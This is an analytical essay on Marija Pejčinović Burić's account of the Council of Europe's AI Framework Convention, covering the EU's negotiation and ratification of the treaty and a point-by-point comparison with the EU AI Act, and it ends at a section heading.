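# Marija Pejčinović Burić on the Council of Europe's AI Convention and the EU AI Act

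## What Pejčinović Burić said about the Convention and the AI Act

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join it commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. Marija Pejčinović Burić, a Croatian politician, was Secretary General of the Council of Europe from 2019 to 2024, while governments negotiated, adopted and began to sign the treaty. She presented it as a treaty for the whole world, and her office described it as complementary to the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the AI law that the European Union was writing in the same years.

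### Two organisations and two kinds of law

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its members include all 27 EU countries, as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member has ratified. The European Council and the Council of the European Union have similar names, but they are EU institutions and not part of the Council of Europe.

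A treaty binds only those who agree to it. They usually sign first to show that they intend to join, then ratify later to make the commitment binding. Even then, the duties fall on governments. In the text that the Council of the EU (2024) circulated, the central obligations begin "Each Party shall", and a party is a state or the EU, not a company. PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, accordingly described the Convention as a text on which ratifying states should base their national laws.

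As an EU regulation, the AI Act needs no such national law to take effect and applies directly to companies and public authorities. If a London firm sells an AI system in France, for example, the AI Act applies to that sale. The Convention, which the United Kingdom has signed, places no duty on the firm. Once the United Kingdom ratifies it, the Convention will oblige the British government to address the risks that such firms create, through British law or other measures.

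Pejčinović Burić spoke for the organisation, but she did not negotiate the treaty and had no vote on it. Governments drafted it in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), where the Swiss official Thomas Schneider led the negotiations, as he recalled in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3*. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers, decided whether to adopt it. Pejčinović Burić knew the EU well, having twice been Croatia's State Secretary for EU Affairs before becoming its foreign minister, according to the biography in the Council of Europe's *Current and Future Challenges of Coordinated Policies on AI Regulation* (2021). In 2019 she was elected Secretary General over Didier Reynders, then Belgium's foreign minister, which surprised everyone, according to Agence Europe's *A number of challenges await Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić*. Reynders later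 became the EU's Commissioner for Justice and met her in that role to discuss the Convention.

The Convention and the AI Act were developed at almost the same time. In Helsinki in 2019, the Council of Europe's ministers approved exploratory work, and an ad hoc committee then produced a feasibility study and a list of elements for a treaty. The European Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. ECNL's *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) reported that the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) held its first plenary on 4 April 2022. The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the CAI finished the Convention's text the next day. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and the Council of Europe opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

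### From a potentially global treaty to a global one, and back

Pejčinović Burić's public case began partly as an appeal to governments that had not joined the negotiations. At a ministerial event on the margins of the UN General Assembly on 18 September 2023, she granted that the treaty "is being drafted in Europe" but argued that it could foster cooperation and policymaking "on a global scale". Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See were already taking part alongside the Council of Europe's 46 member states and the EU. She said that other countries would be welcome if they shared the organisation's aims and values, and invited those present to consider joining. She repeated the argument almost word for word that autumn in European Movement Switzerland's *Interview of Marija Pejčinović Burić, Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024). On 1 November, at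 the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, she presented the draft as a "potentially global treaty", as paraphrased in the Council of Europe's *Secretary General at Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit in Bletchley Park* (2023).

By February 2024, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined the talks, bringing the number of non-members to eleven. In *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given in Kranj, Slovenia, on 5 February, Pejčinović Burić (2024) called the Convention "Made in Europe, but open to the world".

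After the CAI finished its work, she at first called the Convention global without qualification. On 15 March, in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention*, Pejčinović Burić (2024) promised "a global instrument, open to the world". On 17 May, in the Council of Europe's announcement of the adoption, she called it a "first-of-its-kind, global treaty" and a response to the need for a standard with support on different continents. On 5 September, when the first ten signatories (among them the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU) signed it, she again qualified the claim, describing an open treaty with "a potentially global reach". The Council of Europe's headline above her statement still called it the "first ever global treaty on AI".

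The September wording is safer than the "global treaty" of the spring statements. The treaty was "open" from the day it was adopted because its text set out who may join, but its global reach depends on which countries do, and in May 2024 none had. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, had to ratify it before it could bind anyone. Read generously, "global treaty" was still accurate, as a reference to the range of countries that helped draft the treaty and to the fact that others could join.

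### Her arguments for an open treaty

Her starting point was that AI creates problems across borders. In Kranj she described the Council of Europe's business as finding "cross-border solutions to cross-border problems". Her first example was elections, where AI was already disrupting the technology and organisation behind campaigns, sometimes through deliberate attacks. At Bletchley Park she warned of deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings of real people, in political campaigns. Someone can make a deepfake in one country and release it to voters in another, so a government that regulates only the developers on its own territory leaves its elections exposed. She hoped that countries on other continents would ratify the Convention too, because the dangers extend beyond Europe.

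This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker one for a binding treaty, since the tools she listed in Kranj included election guidelines and an ethical charter on AI in the courts, neither of which is a treaty. She had filled this gap in the argument three years earlier, in a recorded message for a conference of the Slovenian EU presidency. In the message, which appears in the Council of Europe's *Conference on the Importance of the Ethical and Human Rights Aspects*, she said that many national and international bodies had written ethical principles for AI, but that those principles had no common basis and no mechanism to supervise them.

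In *EuroDIG 2024*, a speech to a European forum on internet governance on 19 June, Pejčinović Burić (2024) cited two older treaties as evidence that a Council of Europe treaty can spread beyond Europe. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which she called the "international gold standard" in its field, harmonises national laws on computer crime and helps investigators in different countries work together. Convention 108, adopted in 1981, protects people's privacy and personal data. Countries outside Europe can ratify both, and she grouped the AI treaty with them. Her deputy, Bjørn Berge, had already held up the Budapest Convention as the model when the CAI first met, according to the Council of Europe's *Global solutions to artificial intelligence challenges*.

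Both earlier treaties attracted members from outside Europe. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia joined the Budapest Convention, and Argentina, Mexico, Uruguay and several African states joined Convention 108. But the Budapest Convention, which covers cybercrime, gives governments that join it foreign help with evidence held abroad. Convention 108 mostly commits a government to protecting people at home, and the United States has never joined it. The AI Convention also consists largely of promises about what each party will do on its own territory, so Convention 108 is probably a better guide to its prospects than the Budapest Convention.

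She acknowledged in the Swiss interview that an open treaty can also have awkward members. When the Council of Europe expelled Russia over the war against Ukraine, it shut Russia out of the closed conventions, which are for member states only, such as the European Convention on Human Rights. Russia could remain a party to the open ones. She saw an advantage in this because the committee of the Lanzarote Convention, which deals with the sexual exploitation and abuse of children, could question Russia about the Ukrainian children it had abducted. Russia refused to cooperate, and the committee, which could not compel it to, issued a statement deploring the refusal.

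On 15 March Pejčinović Burić said that the Convention's text struck the right regulatory balance "precisely because" governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed. At EuroDIG she listed the contributors as 46 member states, 11 states from outside the organisation, the EU, and 68 academics, businesses and civil society groups. She also pointed out that many non-European governments already knew the content well because they had helped to write it, which is an advantage when persuading them to ratify.

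The long list of participants is better evidence that many states could accept the text than that it is balanced, because negotiators can also reach broad agreement by asking less of everyone. The Convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which the Council of Europe justified by citing differences between legal systems around the world. PACE warmly welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

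She hoped the result would be AI rules that grow more alike in Europe and among countries elsewhere. The Convention works towards this indirectly. It lays down principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, and obliges governments to provide safeguards and remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate. Each party then adjusts its own laws. At EuroDIG she stressed that the principles were technology neutral and would therefore still apply as AI changed. The drawback is that such general principles leave a great deal to each legislature, so two countries can follow them with quite different laws. She also limited her hope to countries that "share our values" and want to take part.

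Pejčinović Burić told the EuroDIG audience that a general treaty "alone is not enough", and she announced further instruments, binding and non-binding, for particular sectors. The Convention she defended in 2024 set out general principles, with much of the detail still to come. She wanted urgent work on bias in AI systems, so that AI would promote equality and not merely avoid discrimination, and she expected the CAI to prepare tools by the end of 2025 for evaluating how parties carry out the treaty. The plan to supplement a general treaty went back to 2021, when ministers asked for one that was binding and urged the organisation to consider additional instruments. The Council of Europe was then considering a binding instrument on autonomous vehicles and another on AI in education.

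### What her office meant by "complementary"

The term "complementarity" first came up in 2021, in reference to organisations rather than laws. On 7 June, about seven weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Pejčinović Burić met Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital affairs. The two stressed "the complementarity and synergies" between the Council of Europe and the EU on AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Secretary General in discussions with senior EU representatives* (2021). In her recorded message for the Slovenian conference, dated 20 July, she said "it is important that our approach is complementary". She was referring to the OECD and the UN as well as the EU, and added that Vestager firmly agreed. This is the closest she came to making the claim in her own words, but the statement does not mention the AI Act.

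The clearest statement about the two laws dates from 12 October 2023, when she met Reynders. According to the Council of Europe's *Secretary General meets European Commissioner for Justice* (2023), their exchange "highlighted the complementarity" of the AI Act and the future Convention. The short official note credits this point to the conversation as a whole and quotes neither of them, so the claim can be attributed to her office but not to her own words. In the speeches, statements and interview described above, she refers to the EU as a partner and one of the negotiators but never names the AI Act. Even on 15 March 2024, two days after the European Parliament passed the AI Act, she celebrated the finished treaty without mentioning the Act.

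Her audience may explain the omission. She was seeking support from governments in the Americas and Asia, and a treaty that looked like EU law repackaged for other countries might have put some of them off. This is a guess, since she never gave it as a reason.

Both texts were still drafts when she met Reynders in October 2023, so the note of their meeting is evidence only of what the two officials intended, and that intention is unclear. In the weakest sense, two laws complement each other if a government can obey both at once. A stronger claim would be that the Convention protects people in countries where the AI Act does not apply, which fits her speeches on openness well. A still stronger claim, for which she offered no argument, would be that the Convention adds something for people inside the EU, who already have the AI Act.

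Others have since used the same vocabulary more carefully. Parona's *The CoE Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act* offers "a complementary view" of the two texts but finds that their shared aims hide a "far more nuanced" relationship. When the European Commission proposed that the EU sign the Convention, it called the treaty "fully compatible" with the AI Act and predicted that it would promote key concepts of the EU's approach among other Council of Europe members and international partners. Pejčinović Burić, who was presenting the treaty as the joint work of several continents, did not describe it as helping the AI Act by spreading the EU's ideas abroad.

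## How the European Union negotiated the Convention and joined it

When the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) first met in April 2022, the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Parliament had yet to agree on it with the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states vote on EU law. All 27 EU countries also sat in the CAI as members of the Council of Europe, so they could have accepted treaty rules that did not fit the AI Act. The European Commission, which had drafted the Act, set out to prevent this.

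### The request for a mandate

The CAI's chair circulated a first text, known as the zero draft, in the summer of 2022. It covered public and private users of AI and would have given people procedural rights in relation to every AI system, regardless of risk. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act placed most duties on high-risk systems and allowed low-risk ones without further restrictions. If EU countries had ratified a treaty like the zero draft, they would probably have had to regulate systems that the Commission meant to leave unrestricted.

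On 18 August the Commission asked the Council of the EU for authority to negotiate the Convention on the Union's behalf. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) explains that the zero draft overlapped heavily with the proposed Act, and that a poorly matched treaty could undermine the "consistency and uniformity" of EU rules. The Commission also wanted the Union to be able to join in its own name, and it asked for a "disconnection clause", which lets EU countries keep applying EU law among themselves where a treaty covers the same matters. The zero draft already provided for both, so the negotiations would mainly concern the treaty's substance.

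### The delay of autumn 2022

The Commission still had no mandate when the CAI held its second plenary in September. In a statement there, the Commission asked for more time to align the treaty with the AI Act. According to Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), the statement effectively barred EU countries from negotiating individually, and the CAI had to move its November plenary to January 2023.

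Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate, and that serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The finding draws partly on an interview with a Commission representative, so it does not rest only on the word of the EU's critics.

Eight civil society groups, several of them observers in the CAI, protested in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*. They argued that the two texts had different purposes and came from different ministries, since those working on the AI Act dealt mainly with the internal market and those working on the treaty were responsible for fundamental rights. They objected to a suggestion that the CAI work on minor provisions, such as the preamble, in the meantime. They added that almost half of the Council of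 Europe's members were outside the EU and would have to wait while the Union settled a law that did not apply to them.

That last objection is hard to answer. The groups were less convincing when they called it "institutionally impossible" to align the two texts without diminishing the Council of Europe, because a general treaty and a detailed regulation can fit together if the treaty leaves enough room. But leaving that room makes the treaty less demanding, which the groups also feared.

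Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, responded on Twitter that the treaty was essential precisely because the AI Act focused on market issues. He called the treaty talks "complementary and urgent". About a year later, Pejčinović Burić's office called the two laws complementary, but Kleijssen had meant something stronger, that the treaty would protect human rights where the Act fell short.

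The CAI was originally due to finish a draft by 15 November 2023 but finished four months late. By then EU legislators had settled the content of the AI Act, so the Commission knew what the EU's own law would require before it had to accept any treaty language.

### What the member states authorised

The member states gave the Commission its mandate on 21 November 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) allowed the Commission to negotiate only on matters within the Union's exclusive competence, meaning fields in which only the EU may conclude an international agreement. The member states kept their right to take part in the talks and to decide later whether to ratify the treaty themselves.

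The Commission objected to the limit in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), calling it "legally incorrect" because unforeseen subjects might come up in the talks. The Commission added that, judging by the zero draft, the entire treaty might fall within exclusive competence anyway. On that reading, the limit excluded nothing and the two sides had only postponed their dispute.

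Governments had also been unsure how to handle national security, which the zero draft covered. In October, the Czech presidency gave them two versions of the mandate in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). In one, the Union would seek to exclude national security from the treaty, to match the AI Act. The other stressed that national security was each state's own responsibility but did not ask for the exclusion. The final decision included the second version's wording on national responsibility. However, Hoxtell recounts that once EU legislators had exempted national security from the AI Act, the Commission insisted on the same exemption in the treaty.

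The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. Its officials reasoned that this would keep out governments that violate human rights, such as China's, because they would never accept the obligations. On this subject the EU insisted on a narrower treaty, and the Convention does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

### The dispute over private companies

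The positions were reversed on private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them by default. The United States, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, wanted it to cover only public bodies and companies acting on their behalf.

The Americans proposed an opt-in, under which companies would stay outside the treaty unless their government chose to include them. The Commission countered with an opt-out, under which the treaty would apply to companies unless a government exempted them. It also wanted time limits on the exemptions, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024). A government could keep its companies outside the treaty under either model, but only the opt-out would require it to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty.

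American officials took this position because Congress had not settled on an approach to regulating AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. If they had accepted duties for all companies, they would have promised legislation that they could not deliver. They told the other delegations that the United States could sign only with the opt-in. Some negotiators hoped the opt-in would also attract other countries that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies.

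American industry pressed the government to keep its position. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter in which three trade associations warned Secretary of State Antony Blinken against surrendering regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". This described the treaty poorly, since Congress would have written any rules for American companies.

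The Commission's main argument was that AI can violate people's rights whoever uses it. A biased hiring system, for example, does much the same harm in a bank as in a ministry. The Commission also argued that exempting companies would conflict with international law, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. It also had to consider the AI Act, which regulates both public and private bodies. The member states' draft instructions of October 2022 had already called for treaty rules covering both. However, the Commission was wary of treaty provisions that went beyond the Act unless they strengthened human rights protection.

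By January 2024 the talks had stalled. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States and its allies threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The next plenary, in March, was to be the last. The Commission was also short of support within the EU, where Germany, France, Spain and at least five other countries preferred a modest treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few.

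The EU could compromise because the AI Act would bind companies in the Union whatever the treaty said. Hoxtell reports that EU officials knew this and that it guided their whole approach to the talks. A weak rule on companies would mainly harm people in countries without a law like the AI Act, the same people the civil society groups had worried about in 2022.

Under the resulting Article 3(1)(b), each party must address the risks that private companies create, but it may choose either to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to those companies or to take "other appropriate measures". The Commission secured a requirement that each party declare which it intends to do.

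Hoxtell and the National Law Review both treat this as a victory for the American opt-in. They are mostly right, since no government has to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies in general. But a pure opt-in would have let governments ignore the private sector altogether, which the final text does not allow. Hoxtell seems to give the EU too much credit for ensuring that the treaty covers companies working for public authorities, because the Americans had been willing to accept that from the start.

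### Who was entitled to join

Once the text was finished, the Commission and the member states had to return to the argument they had postponed in 2022. MLex reported in *EU’s signature of world’s first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* that they were clashing over who had the competence to sign. The EU would join alone if its competence was exclusive. If it shared competence with its members, the treaty would be a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and the individual states would join together.

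The Commission relied on Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU exclusive competence over an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, an agreement can do so if EU law already covers its subject to a large extent. The Commission argued that the AI Act and EU laws on data protection, discrimination, online platforms, political advertising and product liability together covered the Convention's subject to that extent.

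The argument is plausible, but the Commission needed that long list of other laws because the Convention also covers matters such as the integrity of democratic institutions, which the AI Act addresses only partly. The Commission also counted the Convention's coverage of private companies as an overlap "in principle", although it had failed to make that coverage the default.

The case for exclusive EU competence gets stronger as EU law covers more of the Convention's subject matter, but the Convention can then add less for people inside the Union. This also makes it harder to call the two laws complementary.

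The member states accepted the Commission's conclusion in August 2024 in return for several assurances, which are set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024). Only the Union would become a party, but it would seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body of member governments that will follow how the Convention is carried out. Each state could send a representative with the EU delegation, and the Commission would take no position on national security at the Conference. The decision also leaves the division of powers open for future agreements, including any on AI.

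The Union might not get the 27 votes. The parties must adopt the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus, so a single non-EU party could block the request and leave the Union with less weight than its members would have had separately. In that case the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the Union. The disconnection clause that the Commission requested in 2022, now Article 27(2), would then matter more, because it applies mainly to parties that are EU members and no member state is currently a party.

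### From signature to ratification

Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, represented the EU at the signing on 5 September 2024. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, celebrated on X with the words "Europe's AI Act is going global", as Leblanc reported in *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*.

On 3 June 2025 the Commission proposed the next step, called "conclusion" in EU law, which leads to ratification. Article 3 of the decision in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) provides that the Union will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, where applicable. The Commission therefore planned no separate law to carry out the treaty. This internal EU rule does not reduce the Union's obligations to the other parties. If EU legislators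 later weakened the AI Act, the Union would have to meet those obligations by some other means.

The proposal came with a draft declaration on private companies, printed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025). The Union chooses the more demanding option under Article 3(1)(b) and undertakes to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU. It will do so by implementing the AI Act, so the declaration gives companies no new duties. A second declaration limits the Convention to the territories where the EU treaties apply.

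The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article describes the Convention as a global baseline and the AI Act as the higher standard within the Union. The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 at a Committee of Ministers meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The Convention required the EU to submit its declaration on private companies by the time it ratified.

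### The AI Act abroad, or a separate standard

Von der Leyen's remark echoed the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024), which had presented the Convention as a way to spread the EU's approach. Pejčinović Burić instead traced the treaty to "existing human rights and rule of law standards" in a 2023 address to governments in New York.

Hoxtell supports the EU's version, finding that the Commission put its "regulatory DNA" into the treaty. The examples are duties that vary with risk, an emphasis on human dignity, notice to people dealing with an AI system, and controlled environments for testing. But the first three were already in the list of treaty elements that the Council of Europe's earlier committee completed in December 2021, before the Commission had a mandate to negotiate. The EU may still have influenced that list, since the Commission had published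 its AI Act proposal eight months earlier. The definition of an AI system in both the treaty and the Act comes from the OECD. Because the two texts share so many sources, their similarity is weak evidence that one side exported its ideas to the other.

Von der Leyen's line is also misleading about what other countries have to do, because a country can join the Convention without adopting the most distinctive parts of the AI Act. The Act bans certain uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on companies. The Convention only requires parties to assess whether they need bans, and it lets them decide how to deal with companies.

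Pejčinović Burić's description is the better one for countries outside the EU, but it fits the Union itself less well. A government with no AI law will have to check its existing laws against the Convention and fill any gaps, whereas the EU decided before ratifying that its laws were sufficient. The other parties will be able to question that judgment in the Conference of the Parties, to which the Union must report within two years of becoming a party.

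## Does the Convention add to the AI Act? Scope and obligations compared

The Convention and the AI Act overlap heavily, and the Act requires far more of companies. If the EU was right that its existing laws were enough to carry out the Convention, the treaty changes little for people in the EU. But the Convention goes further than the Act on remedies and on protecting democratic institutions, and it could take effect before some of the Act's main rules do.

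### The texts side by side

The table compares the Convention's published text (Council of Europe, 2024) with the AI Act as amended in July 2026. A "provider" develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a "deployer" uses one in its work.

| | The Convention | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Art. 1) | Improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights (Art. 1) |
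| Who has duties | States and the EU (Art. 1(2)) | Public and private providers and deployers, including foreign ones if the system's output is used in the EU (Art. 2) |
| AI system | OECD definition (Art. 2) | Nearly the same definition (Art. 3(1)) |
| Public authorities | Full obligations, also for companies acting on their behalf (Art. 3(1)(a)) | Same basic duties as companies, plus some extra ones (Arts 26, 27) |
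| Private companies | Each party applies the treaty's principles and obligations or takes "other appropriate measures" (Art. 3(1)(b)) | Directly binding duties (Art. 2) |
| National security and defence | Parties may leave out national security activities; defence is outside the treaty (Art. 3(2), 3(4)) | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act (Art. 2(3)) |
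| Research | Outside the treaty before release, unless testing could interfere with rights (Art. 3(3)) | Outside the Act before release, except for testing in real-world conditions (Art. 2(6), 2(8)) |
| Risk | Measures depend on severity and probability; each party considers bans (Arts 1(2), 16) | Ten prohibited practices (Art. 5) and lists of high-risk uses (Art. 6, Annexes I and III) |
| Remedies | Effective remedies, enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain (Arts 14, 15) | Complaint to an authority (Art. 85) and an explanation of some high-risk decisions (Art. 86) |
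| Oversight and penalties | Independent national oversight and reports to the Conference of the Parties; no fines (Arts 23–26) | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office; fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Art. 99) |

The security exemptions differ more in wording than in effect. The Act exempts only systems with an exclusively military, defence or security purpose. The Convention's exemption sounds wider because it covers any activity "related to the protection of" national security. But according to the Explanatory Report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, the Convention still applies to ordinary police work and to civilian uses of systems that security agencies also use. The report can help readers understand the treaty, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

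The difference in purpose matters more in practice. The AI Act is modelled on product safety law, so most of its duties concern how companies build, check and use a system. The Convention is a human rights treaty and focuses more on remedies for people who have been wronged. Under its Article 14, people must receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed". The Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions but gives them no general right to contest those decisions.

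The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of this gap by letting people contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to credit scores on which a lender "draws strongly". The rule may still not cover a decision by a manager who considers an AI recommendation among several other factors. The Convention could help here, but it leaves each party to define "substantially informed", and its duty to provide remedies applies only where a party's other international obligations already require them.

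Article 5 of the Convention requires measures to protect democracy, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and people's fair access to public debate. The AI Act mainly regulates particular uses that affect these matters, such as tools that help judges apply the law or are meant to influence elections. If a ministry flooded its own public consultation with chatbot-written comments, the Act might require little more than labelling, while under the Convention the question would be whether the ministry was undermining a democratic process. But Article 5 only obliges governments to adopt measures that "seek to" prevent such harm.

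### Fixed lists or case-by-case judgment

The AI Act names the uses its legislators considered most dangerous. It bans some, including social scoring, and treats others as high-risk in eight areas, among them policing, education and employment. Under the Convention, each government weighs how severe and how likely the harm is. Article 16 requires it to provide for monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, for testing before release. The government must consider a ban only for uses it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so one that considers social scoring compatible with these principles can allow it.

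The Convention's first draft was stricter than the final text. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that the zero draft of 2022 set out three levels of risk, the highest of which led to direct bans. The drafters had removed the levels by January 2023, and that July they also removed specific rights for people affected by AI, including access to records and review by a human. The final text asks parties only to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Because the negotiations were confidential, Stoyanova could show that the drafters had lowered the protection but could not document why they removed the risk levels.

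European Interest's report on the European Parliament's vote called the AI Act the higher standard. Stoyanova warns against concluding this merely because the Convention lacks risk categories, since the Act's own categories have gaps. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider is the first to decide whether its system meets this test. A tool that sorts files for an asylum officer could therefore escape the high-risk rules, even though it may affect which evidence the officer notices.

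This criticism of the Act is fair, but it only weakly supports the Convention. The Convention's strictest safeguards also apply only when a system has a "significant" effect on human rights, and the Explanatory Report lets each party decide which effects are significant. A government could adopt the Act's exceptions and still comply with the Convention. Stoyanova also sets aside the Act's prohibitions, which are its clearest advantage over the Convention.

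### How the private-sector choice works

Norway chose the more demanding option when it signed in September 2024. Its declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, states that Norway "shall apply the principles and obligations" of Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine signed in May 2025 and declared that it would "take other appropriate measures". By late October 2026, the database listed a declaration on companies from only one other signatory, the EU. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make theirs.

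Once Norway ratifies the Convention, it will need new or existing laws that set rules for companies on the matters the Convention lists, such as risk management and a way for people to complain. Ukraine will have to address the same risks but can choose its methods. These can include "administrative and voluntary measures", according to the Explanatory Report, so an industry code of conduct might be enough.

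Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish because neither necessarily requires new legislation. The choice between them would still matter in a dispute. If people in Norway had nowhere to complain about a company's AI system, another party to the treaty could cite the specific duty in Article 14(2)(c). If the same happened in Ukraine, that party would have to argue from the treaty's general purpose.

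PACE had urged Council of Europe members to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify, according to DataGuidance's *CoE Parliamentary Assembly issues opinion on draft AI convention*. Ukraine could still do so, because parties may amend their declarations at any time, but Norway could use the same clause to switch to the looser option. The drafters expected governments that chose other measures to develop their approach as they regulated the private sector.

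### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, the part of the Act that matters most for this comparison. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking systems.

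Other duties already apply:

- The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Two more, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, have applied since 2 December 2026 under the amended Article 113.
- Most transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market before then had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial.
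- Providers and deployers must support AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus softened this duty, which had required them to ensure a sufficient level.

The Omnibus therefore tightened the bans while delaying the rules that would protect people from ordinary but consequential uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs.

### One hiring tool in four countries

Suppose a private employer uses software to rank job applicants and interviews only the top ten. A rejected 58-year-old applicant suspects that the software ranks older people lower because of their age.

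**In France**, the AI Act gives this applicant little protection today. The ranking is not a prohibited practice, and the transparency rules apply only if the applicant also deals with something like a chatbot. Data protection and age discrimination law apply, but the applicant may struggle to prove how the software works.

A tool launched after 2 December 2027 will count as high-risk. The exception for narrow tasks does not cover systems that profile individuals, and a tool that scores applicants almost certainly does so. The provider will have to examine its data for bias, document the system and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The employer will have to assign someone competent to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. Applicants will be able to request an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. An ordinary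 private employer will not have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights, because Article 27 places that duty mainly on public bodies and companies providing public services.

The applicant will rely on these same rules once the Convention is in force, because the EU is applying the Convention to companies through the AI Act.

The AI Act does not yet apply as domestic law in Norway, which is outside the EU but adopts much of its market law through the European Economic Area (EEA). BAHR's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide from August 2026, reports that the EEA Agreement does not yet include the Act. The government hopes to put a bill before parliament in spring 2027, and the firm thinks the law is unlikely to take effect before mid-2027. The Act can still apply to a Norwegian employer whose software produces output used in the EU, for example by ranking candidates for its Stockholm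 office.

If Norway ratifies the Convention, its government will have to ensure that companies using such tools manage the risks and that applicants whose rights are significantly affected can obtain information and complain. Norwegian law on privacy and discrimination may already meet some of these duties, and a law based on the AI Act would probably meet most of the rest.

Once Ukraine ratifies the Convention, its government will also have to address the risks of hiring software. The Explanatory Report lists "staff recruitment" among the uses that can lead to human rights violations. But Ukraine could respond with guidance for employers, which might give job applicants no new rights against companies. If a Ukrainian agency ranked applicants for a German client, the AI Act would apply, though its high-risk rules would not take effect until December 2027.

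India has not signed the Convention, so the treaty would require nothing there. The AI Act would apply only if there were a link to the EU, such as an Indian contractor screening candidates for a job in Dublin. Otherwise the applicant would depend on Indian law.

The Convention would thus add most in a country like Norway today, which is committed to the full obligations but has no AI law. The Convention could also matter in France if it takes effect early. It needs four more ratifications and enters into force just over three months after the last of them. If the fifth ratification comes by the end of August 2027, the Convention will be in force before the AI Act's rules on hiring tools apply. The EU would then owe the other parties safeguards for job applicants before the main law it has named for providing them covered hiring tools. It could rely on data protection and discrimination law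 instead, which would probably avoid a breach because the treaty allows so much latitude.

### Judgments on complementarity

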